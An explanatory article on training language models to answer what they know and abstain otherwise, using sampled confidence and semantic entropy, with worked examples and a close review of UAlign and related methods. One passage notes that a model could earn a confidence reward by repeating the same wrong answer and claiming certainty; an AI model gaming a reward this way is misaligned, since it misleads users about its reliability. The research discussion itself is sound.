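# Using a language model's confidence and entropy to train it on what it knows

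## Known questions, unknown questions and how models are trained to answer or refuse

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, and answering factual questions is one of its most common uses. Its answers are fluent whether or not they are true. Researchers call a plausible but false answer a hallucination. One way to reduce hallucinations is to train a model to answer the questions it can answer and to say "I don't know" (called abstention or refusal) to the rest. To do this, the trainer has to find the line between the two kinds of question, known as the model's knowledge boundary.

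The usual way to find out what a model knows is to ask it the same question several times and compare the answers. The share of correct answers gives the model's confidence, and how much the answers differ in meaning gives its semantic entropy. Between 2024 and 2026, several research groups built these measurements into training, chiefly in the systems UAlign, FAITH, FISCORE and KARL. Most of the evidence comes from short factual questions and fairly small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so it may not apply to long answers or much larger models.

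### Sampling and temperature

Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. The probability of a sequence is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). To answer a question, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

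A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities. This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so they add up to one. Suppose three tokens could begin an answer, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged. A temperature of 0.2 changes them to roughly 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01, so the most likely token is nearly always chosen. At a temperature of zero it is always chosen, which practitioners call greedy decoding. Even then, two runs can differ for technical reasons. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a paper on training models to solve mathematical problems, notes that the widely used program vLLM gives different outputs for the same input when the number of inputs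 it processes together changes.

A model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, even though the model hasn't changed. It can also give a different wrong answer every time. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

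### Two failures

In the birthday example, the model had no right answer to give but invented a date. A different failure occurs when the model can produce the right answer but misses it in a particular sample, or refuses to answer. Xue, Mi and colleagues (2024), in *UALIGN*, call such facts "weakly known" and aim both to recover them and to stop inventions. These aims conflict because a model that refuses more often will invent less but also withhold more answers it could have given.

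Xue and colleagues sample ten answers to each question at a temperature of 0.2, each time with a different example question and answer in the prompt. They classify a question as known if at least one of the ten answers matches the reference answer (the correct answer supplied with the dataset), and as unknown otherwise. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule to the answers a model generates during training.

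"Known" therefore means something weaker than it does in ordinary speech. One right answer in ten is enough, and it might be a lucky guess. The rule can also label a question unknown when the model sometimes answers it correctly. If each draw independently has a 5% chance of being correct, all ten will be wrong about 60% of the time.

### How training changes the answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. The trainer collects questions paired with the desired responses and adjusts the model to make those responses more probable, token by token. According to Lambert, the calculation is the same as in the model's original training on raw text, except that it usually leaves out the question's tokens, so the model learns only to respond. SFT doesn't take into account what the model would have answered by itself, so if the desired response is a fact the model lacks, training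 still pushes it to state that fact. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new facts at first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them.

A reward model is a second model that scores answers. It is commonly a language model with an added output layer that gives a single number. In the standard recipe that Lambert describes, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, of which a judge preferred one. Training minimizes

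−log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity is small when the preferred answer scores well above the other. With factual questions the trainer can do without a judge's preferences, because there is a reference answer to check against. Xue and colleagues train their reward model simply to classify each sampled answer as right or wrong.

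Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses such scores to change the model being trained, which the field calls the policy. The policy writes an answer and the reward model scores it. Another network, the value function, estimates what score to expect, and the gap between outcome and expectation is the advantage. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. It does this in limited steps: once a token's probability has moved in the desired direction by more than a set proportion, say 20%, PPO stops pushing it until the next batch of answers. A further restraint, the KL penalty, covers the whole of training. The trainer maximizes

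reward − β × KL(policy, starting model),

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model (it is zero if they are identical) and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty matters because a reward model is an imperfect judge. Without some such restraint, training can find answers that score well and are not good.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeekMath model, drops the value function. The policy writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer competes with the rest of its group:

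advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the version of GRPO in which an automatic check awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In a group of ten answers with four correct, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each of the others about −0.82. If only one of the ten is correct, it gets +3 and the others about −0.33, so a correct answer counts more when it is rare. If all ten rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO usually keeps PPO's limited steps and a KL penalty, though Lambert notes that many recent reasoning projects turn the penalty off.

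### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

All of these methods depend on how answers are scored, and the most common scoring rule is a poor one for teaching refusal. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average and a refusal scores none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that refusing is never the best response under such scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanied their paper, gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday. The guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its average score is still higher than that of "I don't know".

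Nine of the ten popular benchmarks (standard tests for models) that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for refusing. Accuracy alone can hide a large difference in how often models give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and refused 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and refused 52%.

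As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors. They would state a threshold t in the question's instructions, give one point for a correct answer and zero for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. An answer with probability p of being correct then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is one point when t is 0.5 and nine points when t is 0.9.

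This argument is about incentives in tests and does not by itself show what training does to a model. Gao and colleagues tested that directly by training two models with GRPO on Natural Questions, a set of real queries to Google's search engine, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. Before training, with a prompt that allowed it to abstain, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 32.5% of the test questions. After training it refused none, while its correct answers rose from 23.0% to 37.0% and its wrong answers from 44.5% to 63.0%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also stopped refusing, but it had refused only 6.0% before training, and its wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 43.7% because it answered many more questions correctly. Right-or-wrong rewards can therefore improve accuracy considerably without necessarily increasing errors, but they eliminated refusal in both models.

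This is expected from the GRPO formula, because the reward sometimes makes refusals less likely but never makes them more likely. If a group contains a correct answer, a refusal gets the same negative advantage as a wrong answer. If it doesn't, all the rewards are zero, and so are all the advantages.

### Six outcomes and two scores

A fairer assessment must record whether the model could have answered. Each question is known or unknown, and each response is correct, incorrect or a refusal, so there are six possible outcomes. The invented counts below are for two models that each face 100 questions, 60 known and 40 unknown.

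| Outcome | Model that always answers | Model that sometimes refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Known, correct | 48 | 42 |
| Known, incorrect | 12 | 6 |
| Known, refused | 0 | 12 |
| Unknown, correct | 2 | 1 |
| Unknown, incorrect | 38 | 9 |
| Unknown, refused | 0 | 30 |

A model can correctly answer a question labeled unknown, because the label comes from a limited number of earlier samples and a new answer may be correct even though those were wrong.

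Xue and colleagues compute two scores from these outcomes:

Precision = known and correct / all known questions

Truthfulness = (known and correct + unknown and refused) / all questions

The model that always answers has a Precision of 48/60, or 80%, and a Truthfulness of 48/100, or 48%. The model that sometimes refuses has a Precision of 42/60, or 70%, and a Truthfulness of (42 + 30)/100, or 72%. The first model has the higher ordinary accuracy, 50% to 43%. Xue and colleagues treat a correct answer to an unknown question as a guess, so it doesn't count towards Precision or Truthfulness.

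Precision here is the share of known questions that the model answers correctly, rather than the usual share of correct answers among the answers given. Unknown questions don't affect it, so a model can invent an answer to every one of them and still have perfect Precision. Xue and colleagues say they added Truthfulness because Precision alone would favor overcautious models, but their formula does the reverse, since every refusal of a known question lowers Precision. Truthfulness depends on how hard the test is. A model that refused everything would score 40% on these 100 questions, and 80% if 80 of them were unknown. It therefore makes sense to read the two scores together and to compare models on the same test.

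### Where a signal can enter training

A trainer can use measured confidence or semantic entropy in the answer labels, the prompt, the reward model's input or the reward rule. Xue and colleagues change the labels, replacing the reference answer to every unknown question with "Sorry, I don't know." before training on it. Putting the measurement next to the question in the prompt lets the model take it into account as it answers. Giving the measurement to the reward model makes its judgment of an answer depend partly on how well the answering model knows the subject. Gao and colleagues use the reward rule, rewarding a refusal when none of the sampled answers is correct and penalizing it when at least one is.

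## Measuring confidence and entropy from sampled answers

Confidence and entropy both come from the same K sampled answers. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses six answers per question, and Xue and colleagues use ten.

### Comparing answers with the reference

The formula for confidence is

confidence = number of matching answers / K

Deciding what counts as a match is difficult. Exact comparison is too strict, because it rejects "Golding" when the reference is "William Golding". Xue and colleagues therefore accept an answer if it contains the reference or the reference contains it. In their check, this rule correctly judged 18 of 20 responses that exact comparison had misjudged. However, they chose the 20 to show where exact comparison is too strict, so the result is weak evidence of how often the looser rule accepts wrong answers. If the reference is "York", for example, the rule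 accepts "New York". Dong and colleagues use the same rule. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce FAITH and four other methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*. They point out that the rule can also give credit for incomplete answers.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and it grows as more outcomes share the probability more evenly. Applying it directly to text is misleading, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). If these count as three different answers, the entropy is 0.94, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". If the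 two forms of "Paris" count as one answer with probability 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.33. Semantic entropy is the entropy calculated after merging answers that mean the same thing.

Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. They check this with DeBERTa, a smaller language model trained to classify whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They give DeBERTa the question along with each answer, because the single word "Paris" implies nothing by itself. "May 1945" implies "1945", but "1945" doesn't imply "May 1945", so these two answers stay in separate groups.

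The program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with one member of every existing group. If it finds a match, it adds the answer to that group; otherwise, it starts a new one. Ten answers need at most 45 comparisons, which take little compute compared with generating the answers. Kuhn and colleagues checked the method against 300 answers they had labeled by hand. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions written by trivia enthusiasts, and 95.5% of the time on CoQA, where the model answers questions about a passage it is given.

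With the groups in place, Xue and colleagues compute

p(s) = number of answers in group s / K

semantic entropy = −Σ p(s) × ln p(s)

where the sum runs over all the groups. Because the formula uses the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. For ten answers, the result lies between 0 (all have the same meaning) and ln 10, or about 2.30 (all have different meanings). Kuhn and colleagues and Dong and colleagues define p(s) slightly differently, by adding up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in the group. Counting is simpler and needs only the text of the answers.

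Confidence and entropy use different tests for whether two answers are the same, which can produce odd results. Suppose the reference is "May 1945" and the model answers "May 1945" five times and "1945" five times. The matching rule accepts all ten answers, so the confidence is 1. But the entropy calculation treats "May 1945" and "1945" as different answers, so the entropy is 0.69 nats, the same as if the model had been split evenly between a right answer and a wrong one.

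### Four sets of ten answers

The table shows four possible results of sampling ten answers to a question.

| Set | Ten sampled answers | Confidence | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten correct | 1 | 0 |
| B | The same wrong answer ten times | 0 | 0 |
| C | Four correct, six with the same wrong answer | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| D | Four correct, six with different wrong answers | 0.4 | 1.75 |

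Set C has two groups, with shares of 0.4 and 0.6, so its entropy is −(0.4 × ln 0.4 + 0.6 × ln 0.6), or about 0.67. Set D has one group with a share of 0.4 and six with a share of 0.1 each, so its entropy is about 1.75.

Entropy alone can't distinguish A from B because the model is equally consistent in both. Only the reference answer shows that it is right in one and wrong in the other. Confidence alone can't distinguish C from D. Choosing the most common answer would give the wrong result in C but the right one in D, where the correct answer is four times as common as any other.

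Xue and colleagues make this argument with an example in which the correct answer, "The U.S.", has a confidence of 40%. A system that considered only the confidence might refuse to answer, but the high entropy shows that the alternatives are weaker still, so the model should answer. This works only if both numbers are available, because a model that gave one wrong answer four times and six other wrong answers once each would have the same entropy as D.

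*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (An and Xu, 2025) groups answers the same way but scores each answer by the size of its group. In set C, a correct answer scores four and a wrong answer scores six. The measure needs no reference answer, but like entropy, it can favor a common wrong answer.

### How often sampling misses a known answer

A question that the model can sometimes answer still gets the label "unknown" if all K samples are wrong. If each sample is independently correct with probability p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^K.

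| Chance that one sample is correct | All six samples wrong | All ten samples wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 35% |
| 20% | 26% | 11% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.1% |

Six samples are enough to detect knowledge of a fact that the model gets right half the time, but far too few for a fact it gets right one time in ten. Dong and colleagues justify using six by assuming that a model with the relevant knowledge answers correctly at least half the time. Six wrong answers in a row would then be very unlikely, so they conclude that the model probably lacks the knowledge. Five samples would already meet their 5% threshold, but the conclusion depends on the assumption. At the same threshold, it takes 14 wrong answers in a row to rule out a 20% chance of a correct answer, and 29 to rule out a 10% chance. The "weakly known" facts that UAlign is meant to recover are likely to be in this 10–20% range.

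More samples also increase the opposite error, counting a question as known when the model is only guessing. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right each time, so ten samples will almost always include a correct answer, which is enough for the question to count as known.

Dong and colleagues also tested larger values of K by training Llama-3-8B on data built with 6, 8, 10 and 12 samples. They report no noticeable improvement beyond six. That is fair for Precision, whose average over the three in-domain datasets went from 73.8% to 75.2%, but not for Truthfulness, which rose from 45.7% to 48.8% on those datasets and from 33.8% to 38.3% on the out-of-domain set WebQuestions. Part of this rise may be an artifact, because Truthfulness counts a correct answer only if the question is labeled as known, and more questions get that label when K is larger.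 If the test questions were also labeled using the larger K, the score could rise without any change in the model's answers.

Xue and colleagues compared 1, 4, 7 and 10 samples on TriviaQA. They stopped at ten because both scores improved considerably at first and then leveled off. Because the answers are only a few words long, sampling answers to 10,000 questions from Llama-3-8B took 18 minutes with one answer per question and only 25 minutes with ten. The time needed for extra samples would matter much more for long answers.

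### The effect of temperature

The probability p in these calculations depends on the sampling temperature as well as on the model. Suppose the three tokens in the earlier temperature example are complete answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 then changes their probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. If the second answer is correct, the expected confidence falls from 0.3 to 0.07, and the chance that all ten samples are wrong rises from 3% to 48%. If the first answer is correct, the expected confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.92. The entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.31 nats in both cases. A low temperature therefore moves confidence towards 0 or 1 and entropy towards 0, even though the model is the same.

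A high temperature yields more varied answers but also more mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues tried several temperatures on TriviaQA and found that semantic entropy best distinguished right from wrong answers at 0.5. Dong and colleagues sample at 0.2, as do Xue and colleagues, while An and Xu sample at 1.0 during training. Because these temperatures differ, a confidence of 0.4 doesn't mean the same thing in every system.

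### Predicting the signals for new questions

Computing accuracy-based confidence requires a reference answer, which is available during training but not for a user's question. Semantic entropy can be measured without one, but this requires generating and grouping K answers for every new question. The usual solution to both problems is to train a model to predict confidence and entropy.

Xue and colleagues train two predictors, one for confidence and one for entropy, and later feed their outputs to the model that answers. Each predictor is a copy of the original model with extra trained parameters that make up less than 1% of the total. It reads only the question and predicts the number that sampling would have produced. It can therefore learn which kinds of questions are hard for the model, but it can't judge whether a particular answer is right.

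The standard score for such predictions is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two correct answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, three are in the right order (all but 0.6 and 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Random confidences would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. For entropy, the order is reversed because correct answers should have lower values. AUROC measures only the ranking. If every correct answer had a confidence of 0.02 and every wrong one 0.01, the AUROC would be 1, even though 0.02 is far too low a probability for answers that are all correct.

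On TriviaQA, the confidence predictor of Xue and colleagues has an AUROC of 80.45 out of 100 for Llama-3-8B and 82.19 for Mistral-7B. A correct answer therefore ranks above a wrong one about four times in five. The entropy predictor scores somewhat lower. Both do better than three common alternatives that require no training:

- **Token probability** uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, usually averaged so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage. It is almost free, but it mixes up doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording.
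- **P(True)** shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and takes the probability of the reply "True" as the confidence.
- **Stated confidence** has the model write down how certain it is, as a number or in words.

The comparison favors the predictors because Xue and colleagues trained them on questions from TriviaQA itself. It shows that the predictors can learn sampled confidence and that learning it is useful, but it doesn't show that they would keep their lead on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

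Semantic entropy can be about as informative when measured directly. Kuhn and colleagues report that it had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA for OPT, an older model with 30 billion parameters. Counting the different meanings among ten answers gave 0.79. The model gave an average of 3.89 different meanings when it had the question wrong and 1.89 when it had it right. Another measure takes less compute because it uses only the first token of the answer and requires no repeated sampling. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, computed the entropy of the model's probabilities for that token in 16 open models. Its AUROC for detecting errors was between about 0.6 and 0.85.

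Dong and colleagues instead train a predictor that assigns each question to one of four states, according to whether the confidence is above zero and whether the entropy is zero. To measure how much accuracy is lost by predicting the states, they replaced them at test time with states measured from sampled answers. Average in-domain Precision rose from 73.8% to 75.1% for Llama-3-8B and was practically unchanged for Mistral-7B. By their description, the sampled version uses the reference answers to the test questions, so it is an upper limit that no deployed system could reach. The gap would be small if the predictor were good, but also if the answering model made little use of the state it was given.

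An independent check by Amatya and colleagues suggests that the predictor is informative. They trained their own version on Llama-3-8B, and its predictions matched the states stored in the FAITH release for 87.5% of test questions. The stronger evidence is that, on all four datasets, the model correctly answered questions predicted to be known more than twice as often as those predicted to be unknown.

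### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Too Consistent to Detect* that cases like set B, in which the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, are common enough to matter. They took the answer that a model gives at a temperature of zero, drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science exam questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these made up a larger share of the total.

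Tan and colleagues then measured how well several methods separate each kind of error from correct answers. These are the AUROC values for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA:

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| P(True) | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| The same probe combined with a probe of a second model | 0.95 | 0.85 |

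On self-consistent errors, semantic entropy fell from nearly the best method to little better than chance, and for some of the other models it was worse than chance. This follows almost directly from the definition, because a self-consistent error is one for which the sampled answers don't vary. It is more informative that every other method also did worse, including the probe, a small classifier that is trained to recognize errors from a model's internal activations and doesn't depend on sampling.

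The last row of the table suggests that using a second model can partly remedy this. Different models tend to repeat different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. The activations of a second model reading the same answer therefore contain information that the first model's samples lack.

These errors are a reason to keep using reference answers during training. Accuracy-based confidence is correctly zero for set B, whereas a method based only on agreement would treat set B like set A. An and Xu add a separate reward for correct answers because a model could otherwise earn the full confidence reward by giving the same wrong answer every time and saying that it was sure. The protection is weaker after training, when there are no reference answers, because the predictor has to estimate from the question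 alone whether the model is likely to be confidently wrong.

### Answers that sampling misses

Sampling can also underestimate what a model knows. In the most extreme cases, reported in *Inside-Out* (2025), a model scored the correct answer above every incorrect candidate but never produced it in 1,000 attempts, so no practical value of K would show that the model knew the answer.

Milder cases seem to be common. According to *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024), Llama-3-8B's first choice was correct for 17.2% of questions drawn from the database DBpedia, but the correct answer was among its five most probable choices for 57.9%. A wrong first choice is therefore weak evidence of ignorance, although the model didn't necessarily know every correct answer in its top five, since five plausible candidates will sometimes include the right one by luck.

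To find where models lose such answers, Sok and colleagues gave each model the first token of the correct answer and let it complete the rest. On answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, and 40% to 50% in all but the three weakest of the 16 models. The share didn't shrink with model size, even at 70 and 72 billion parameters. A random first token lowered accuracy, so the improvement came from having the right token.

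A model given the correct first token as a hint might guess the rest without having known the answer. To test for this, Sok and colleagues compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that began the same type of answer and to which the model assigned equal probability. The models were more confident when continuing from the correct tokens. Reasoning before answering, without a hint, also corrected most of the errors that the hint had corrected. Some guessing surely remains, but both results suggest that the models already had much of the knowledge.

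A question can be labelled "unknown" even when the model has stored the answer. The hint corrected about two-thirds of the errors in which the right first token had been the model's second to fifth choice. Sampling at a moderate temperature could find some of these answers, but sampling at 0.2 would often miss them. The hint corrected a smaller share, under a third, of the errors in which the right token ranked below the top thousand, where ten samples would almost never find it. Training a model to refuse questions it could answer with the hint teaches it to withhold facts it has stored. The loss may be smaller than this suggests, however. When Sok and colleagues had the models try different first characters without knowing the correct answer, accuracy improved little because the models still preferred their own wrong starts.

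## Adding confidence and entropy to the prompt and the reward model: UAlign

UAlign adds confidence and semantic entropy to both the policy's prompt and the input of the reward model that scores the policy's answers. Xue and colleagues released it in December 2024 and published it at the ACL 2025 conference. They believe it is the first system to use uncertainty estimates explicitly when training a language model to be factual, though a chatbot experiment from 2020 had already done part of this.

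### Confidence tokens in a chatbot

In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) wanted BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, to express confidence in words that matched its chance of being right. It answered only 4.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly but sounded confident in 29% of its answers, and 13.7% of those confident answers were correct.

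They trained a "calibrator", a small network that uses the chatbot's internal activations for the question and the answer to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. They also fine-tuned the chatbot to respond to three control tokens, markers in its input that set whether the reply admits ignorance, expresses doubt or sounds confident. At first, changing the tone often changed the answer too, so they added a second round of fine-tuning in which the input also included the chatbot's original answer and a token for keeping its content. After this round, the chatbot kept 88% of its correct answers when made to sound confident, up from 57%.

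In the finished system, the chatbot writes an answer, the calibrator estimates its chance of being correct, and the chatbot rewrites it in a confident tone if the estimate passes a threshold of 0.375 or a doubtful tone if it doesn't. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the share of confident answers that were correct rose from 13.7% to 38.9%. The chatbot achieved this by sounding confident in only 72 of 3,793 test answers, down from 1,062, so the number that were both confident and correct fell from about 145 to 28. Doubtful answers could still mislead. When asked about the frogmouth, a bird, the adjusted chatbot replied that it wasn't sure but thought it was a freshwater fish.

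Mielke and colleagues had already estimated how likely a model was to be right, put the estimate in its input and trained it to respond to that estimate. They also found that a calibrator that saw only the question was almost as good as the full version, and UAlign's predictors also use only the question. But Mielke and colleagues' control token changed only the tone of the answer, and their system always attempted one. They didn't measure confidence by repeated sampling or use reinforcement learning. UAlign's claim to be first therefore holds only for giving sampled confidence and entropy to both the policy and the reward model. Xue and colleagues cite the earlier work as an example of estimating confidence but don't discuss its control tokens.

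### Building the training data

UAlign's training questions come from TriviaQA, SciQ and NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions with short answers. To save compute, Xue and colleagues use only half of the TriviaQA and NQ-Open training questions, which leaves about 94,000 in total. The original model answers each question ten times at a temperature of 0.2.

Each of the ten prompts contains one solved example, such as which William wrote *Lord of the Flies* (answer "Golding") or which element the Curies discovered along with polonium (answer "Radium"). The examples show the model what format to use, and varying them keeps any single example from having too much influence. The sampled answers can therefore differ because of the prompt as well as by chance, and at such a low temperature, the prompts may account for much of the variety.

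For each question, the dataset then contains the ten answers, a label marking each as right or wrong, the confidence, the entropy and the reference answer. If the question is unknown, a refusal replaces the reference answer. R-Tuning, an earlier method that teaches refusal by fine-tuning, makes the same replacement.

### The predictors and the reward model

Training produces four models: a confidence predictor, an entropy predictor, a reward model and the policy. For each one, training adjusts only a small set of extra parameters (an adapter), so all four can share one copy of the original model.

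The confidence predictor reads the question and writes the confidence as text. Training minimizes

−ln p(measured confidence | question),

where p is the probability that the predictor assigns to the measured value. The entropy predictor has the same loss with entropy in place of confidence. Only the probability of the exact value matters, so the loss gives no credit for being close. If the measured confidence is 0.4, a predictor that puts all its remaining probability on 0.5 has the same loss as one that puts it on 1. With ten samples there are only 11 possible confidences, so the predictor is in effect choosing among 11 labels.

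The reward model reads the question, one sampled answer and both numbers, and estimates the probability q that the answer is correct. Its loss is

−z × ln q − (1 − z) × ln(1 − q),

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reward model gives a correct answer a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22. If it gives a wrong answer the same probability, the loss is 1.61. The trained reward model for Llama-3-8B correctly classified 86.7% of answers to TriviaQA test questions.

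In the published formula, the reward model trains on measured confidence and entropy. A measured confidence of 0 means that all ten sampled answers are wrong, and 1 means that all ten are right, so the reward model can classify these answers from the confidence alone. During PPO, it receives predicted values instead, which contain errors. If it has learned to rely on exact values, it could give a correct answer a low score because the predicted confidence is too low.

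It is also unclear how the reward model learns to reward refusals. The formula covers only sampled answers, and for an unknown question these are all wrong. The reward model can learn from them that any factual answer to such a question deserves a low score, but not that "Sorry, I don't know." deserves a high one. It could learn this directly if its training data also included the refusals that replaced the reference answers, but Xue and colleagues don't say whether the data included them.

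### The prompt and the PPO objective

When the policy trains with PPO, the two predictors first read the question, and their outputs go into the prompt after it. This invented example shows the idea, though the wording is not UAlign's own:

```
Answer the following question from your own knowledge.
Question: Which element did the Curies discover along with polonium?
Confidence: 0.4
Semantic entropy: 1.75
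Answer:
```

These numbers would fit a question to which the original model gave four correct answers and six different wrong ones. Xue and colleagues compare the numbers to a reasoning step written before the answer. The original model was not trained to use a confidence of 0.4, so the policy has to learn from the rewards which responses score well at each value.

The policy writes an answer, and the reward model scores it using the same two numbers. In words, PPO maximizes the average of

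score of the answer − β × (distance between the policy and the starting model).

In symbols, this is

θ(x, y, c, e) − β × KL[π(x, c, e) ‖ π₀(x)],

where x is the question, y the answer, c the predicted confidence and e the predicted entropy. θ is the reward model, π the policy and π₀ the starting model.

In the formula, the starting model sees only the question, but Xue and colleagues describe it as seeing the confidence and entropy too. If it sees only the question, the KL penalty also discourages the trained model from changing its output in response to those two numbers, even though UAlign is meant to teach it to do so.

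After training, the system answers a new question in the same way, but without the reward model. The predictors supply the confidence and entropy values, and the policy writes one answer.

### Results

Xue and colleagues tested UAlign on new questions from the three training datasets and on LSQA, an out-of-domain set of 1,025 questions about the language and culture of several countries. They compared it with a range of other methods, including these three:

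- **Plain PPO** is UAlign without confidence or entropy in either the prompt or the reward model.
- **R-Tuning** fine-tunes the model on reference answers for known questions and refusals for unknown ones.
- **RLKF** (reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback) also uses PPO, but its reward model learns from the internal activations of the language model.

The table also includes the original models, prompted with two solved examples. In-domain scores are averages over the three datasets, and all scores are percentages.

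| Model and method | In-domain Precision | In-domain Truthfulness | LSQA Precision | LSQA Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, prompting only | 65.6 | 40.3 | 77.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, R-Tuning | 64.0 | 39.5 | 71.5 | 52.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, plain PPO | 68.7 | 41.7 | 72.2 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, RLKF | 68.1 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, UAlign | 70.7 | 43.7 | 79.6 | 55.9 |
| Mistral-7B, prompting only | 66.2 | 38.4 | 74.1 | 47.7 |
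| Mistral-7B, R-Tuning | 59.5 | 36.0 | 64.7 | 44.1 |
| Mistral-7B, plain PPO | 68.1 | 39.5 | 74.5 | 49.7 |
| Mistral-7B, RLKF | 67.7 | 39.7 | 74.2 | 49.2 |
| Mistral-7B, UAlign | 69.8 | 41.8 | 76.3 | 52.9 |

Three of these averages differ from the published ones, which don't match the scores for the individual datasets. For Precision, the published averages are 68.0% for plain PPO on Llama-3-8B and 70.8% for UAlign on Mistral-7B. Both errors favor UAlign. They make its lead over plain PPO about 2.7 points on each model, when the individual scores give 2.0 points on Llama-3-8B and 1.7 on Mistral-7B. (The third error, in the Truthfulness of R-Tuning on Mistral-7B, is smaller and favors R-Tuning.)

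UAlign still has the highest score in every column for both models. Plain PPO is the most informative comparison because it differs only in leaving out confidence and entropy. The TriviaQA results are the most reliable because that dataset has almost 10,000 test questions. On TriviaQA, UAlign beat plain PPO by 2.8 points in Precision and 1.9 in Truthfulness with Llama-3-8B, and by 2.9 and 4.0 points with Mistral-7B. SciQ and LSQA have only about 1,000 test questions each, so a Truthfulness score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. UAlign's 2.2-point lead in Truthfulness on SciQ with Llama-3-8B could be due to chance, but its 7.4-point lead on LSQA with the same model is probably real.

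With Llama-3-8B, the other three training methods in the table all did worse than prompting alone on LSQA, the unfamiliar dataset. Plain PPO lost about five points on both measures, while UAlign gained two to three. One possible reason is that UAlign's predictors work well enough on new questions to help the policy identify difficult ones, but the comparison can't show this directly. Plain PPO omits the confidence and entropy values from both the prompt and the reward model, and Xue and colleagues didn't test a version of UAlign that used them in only one of the two.

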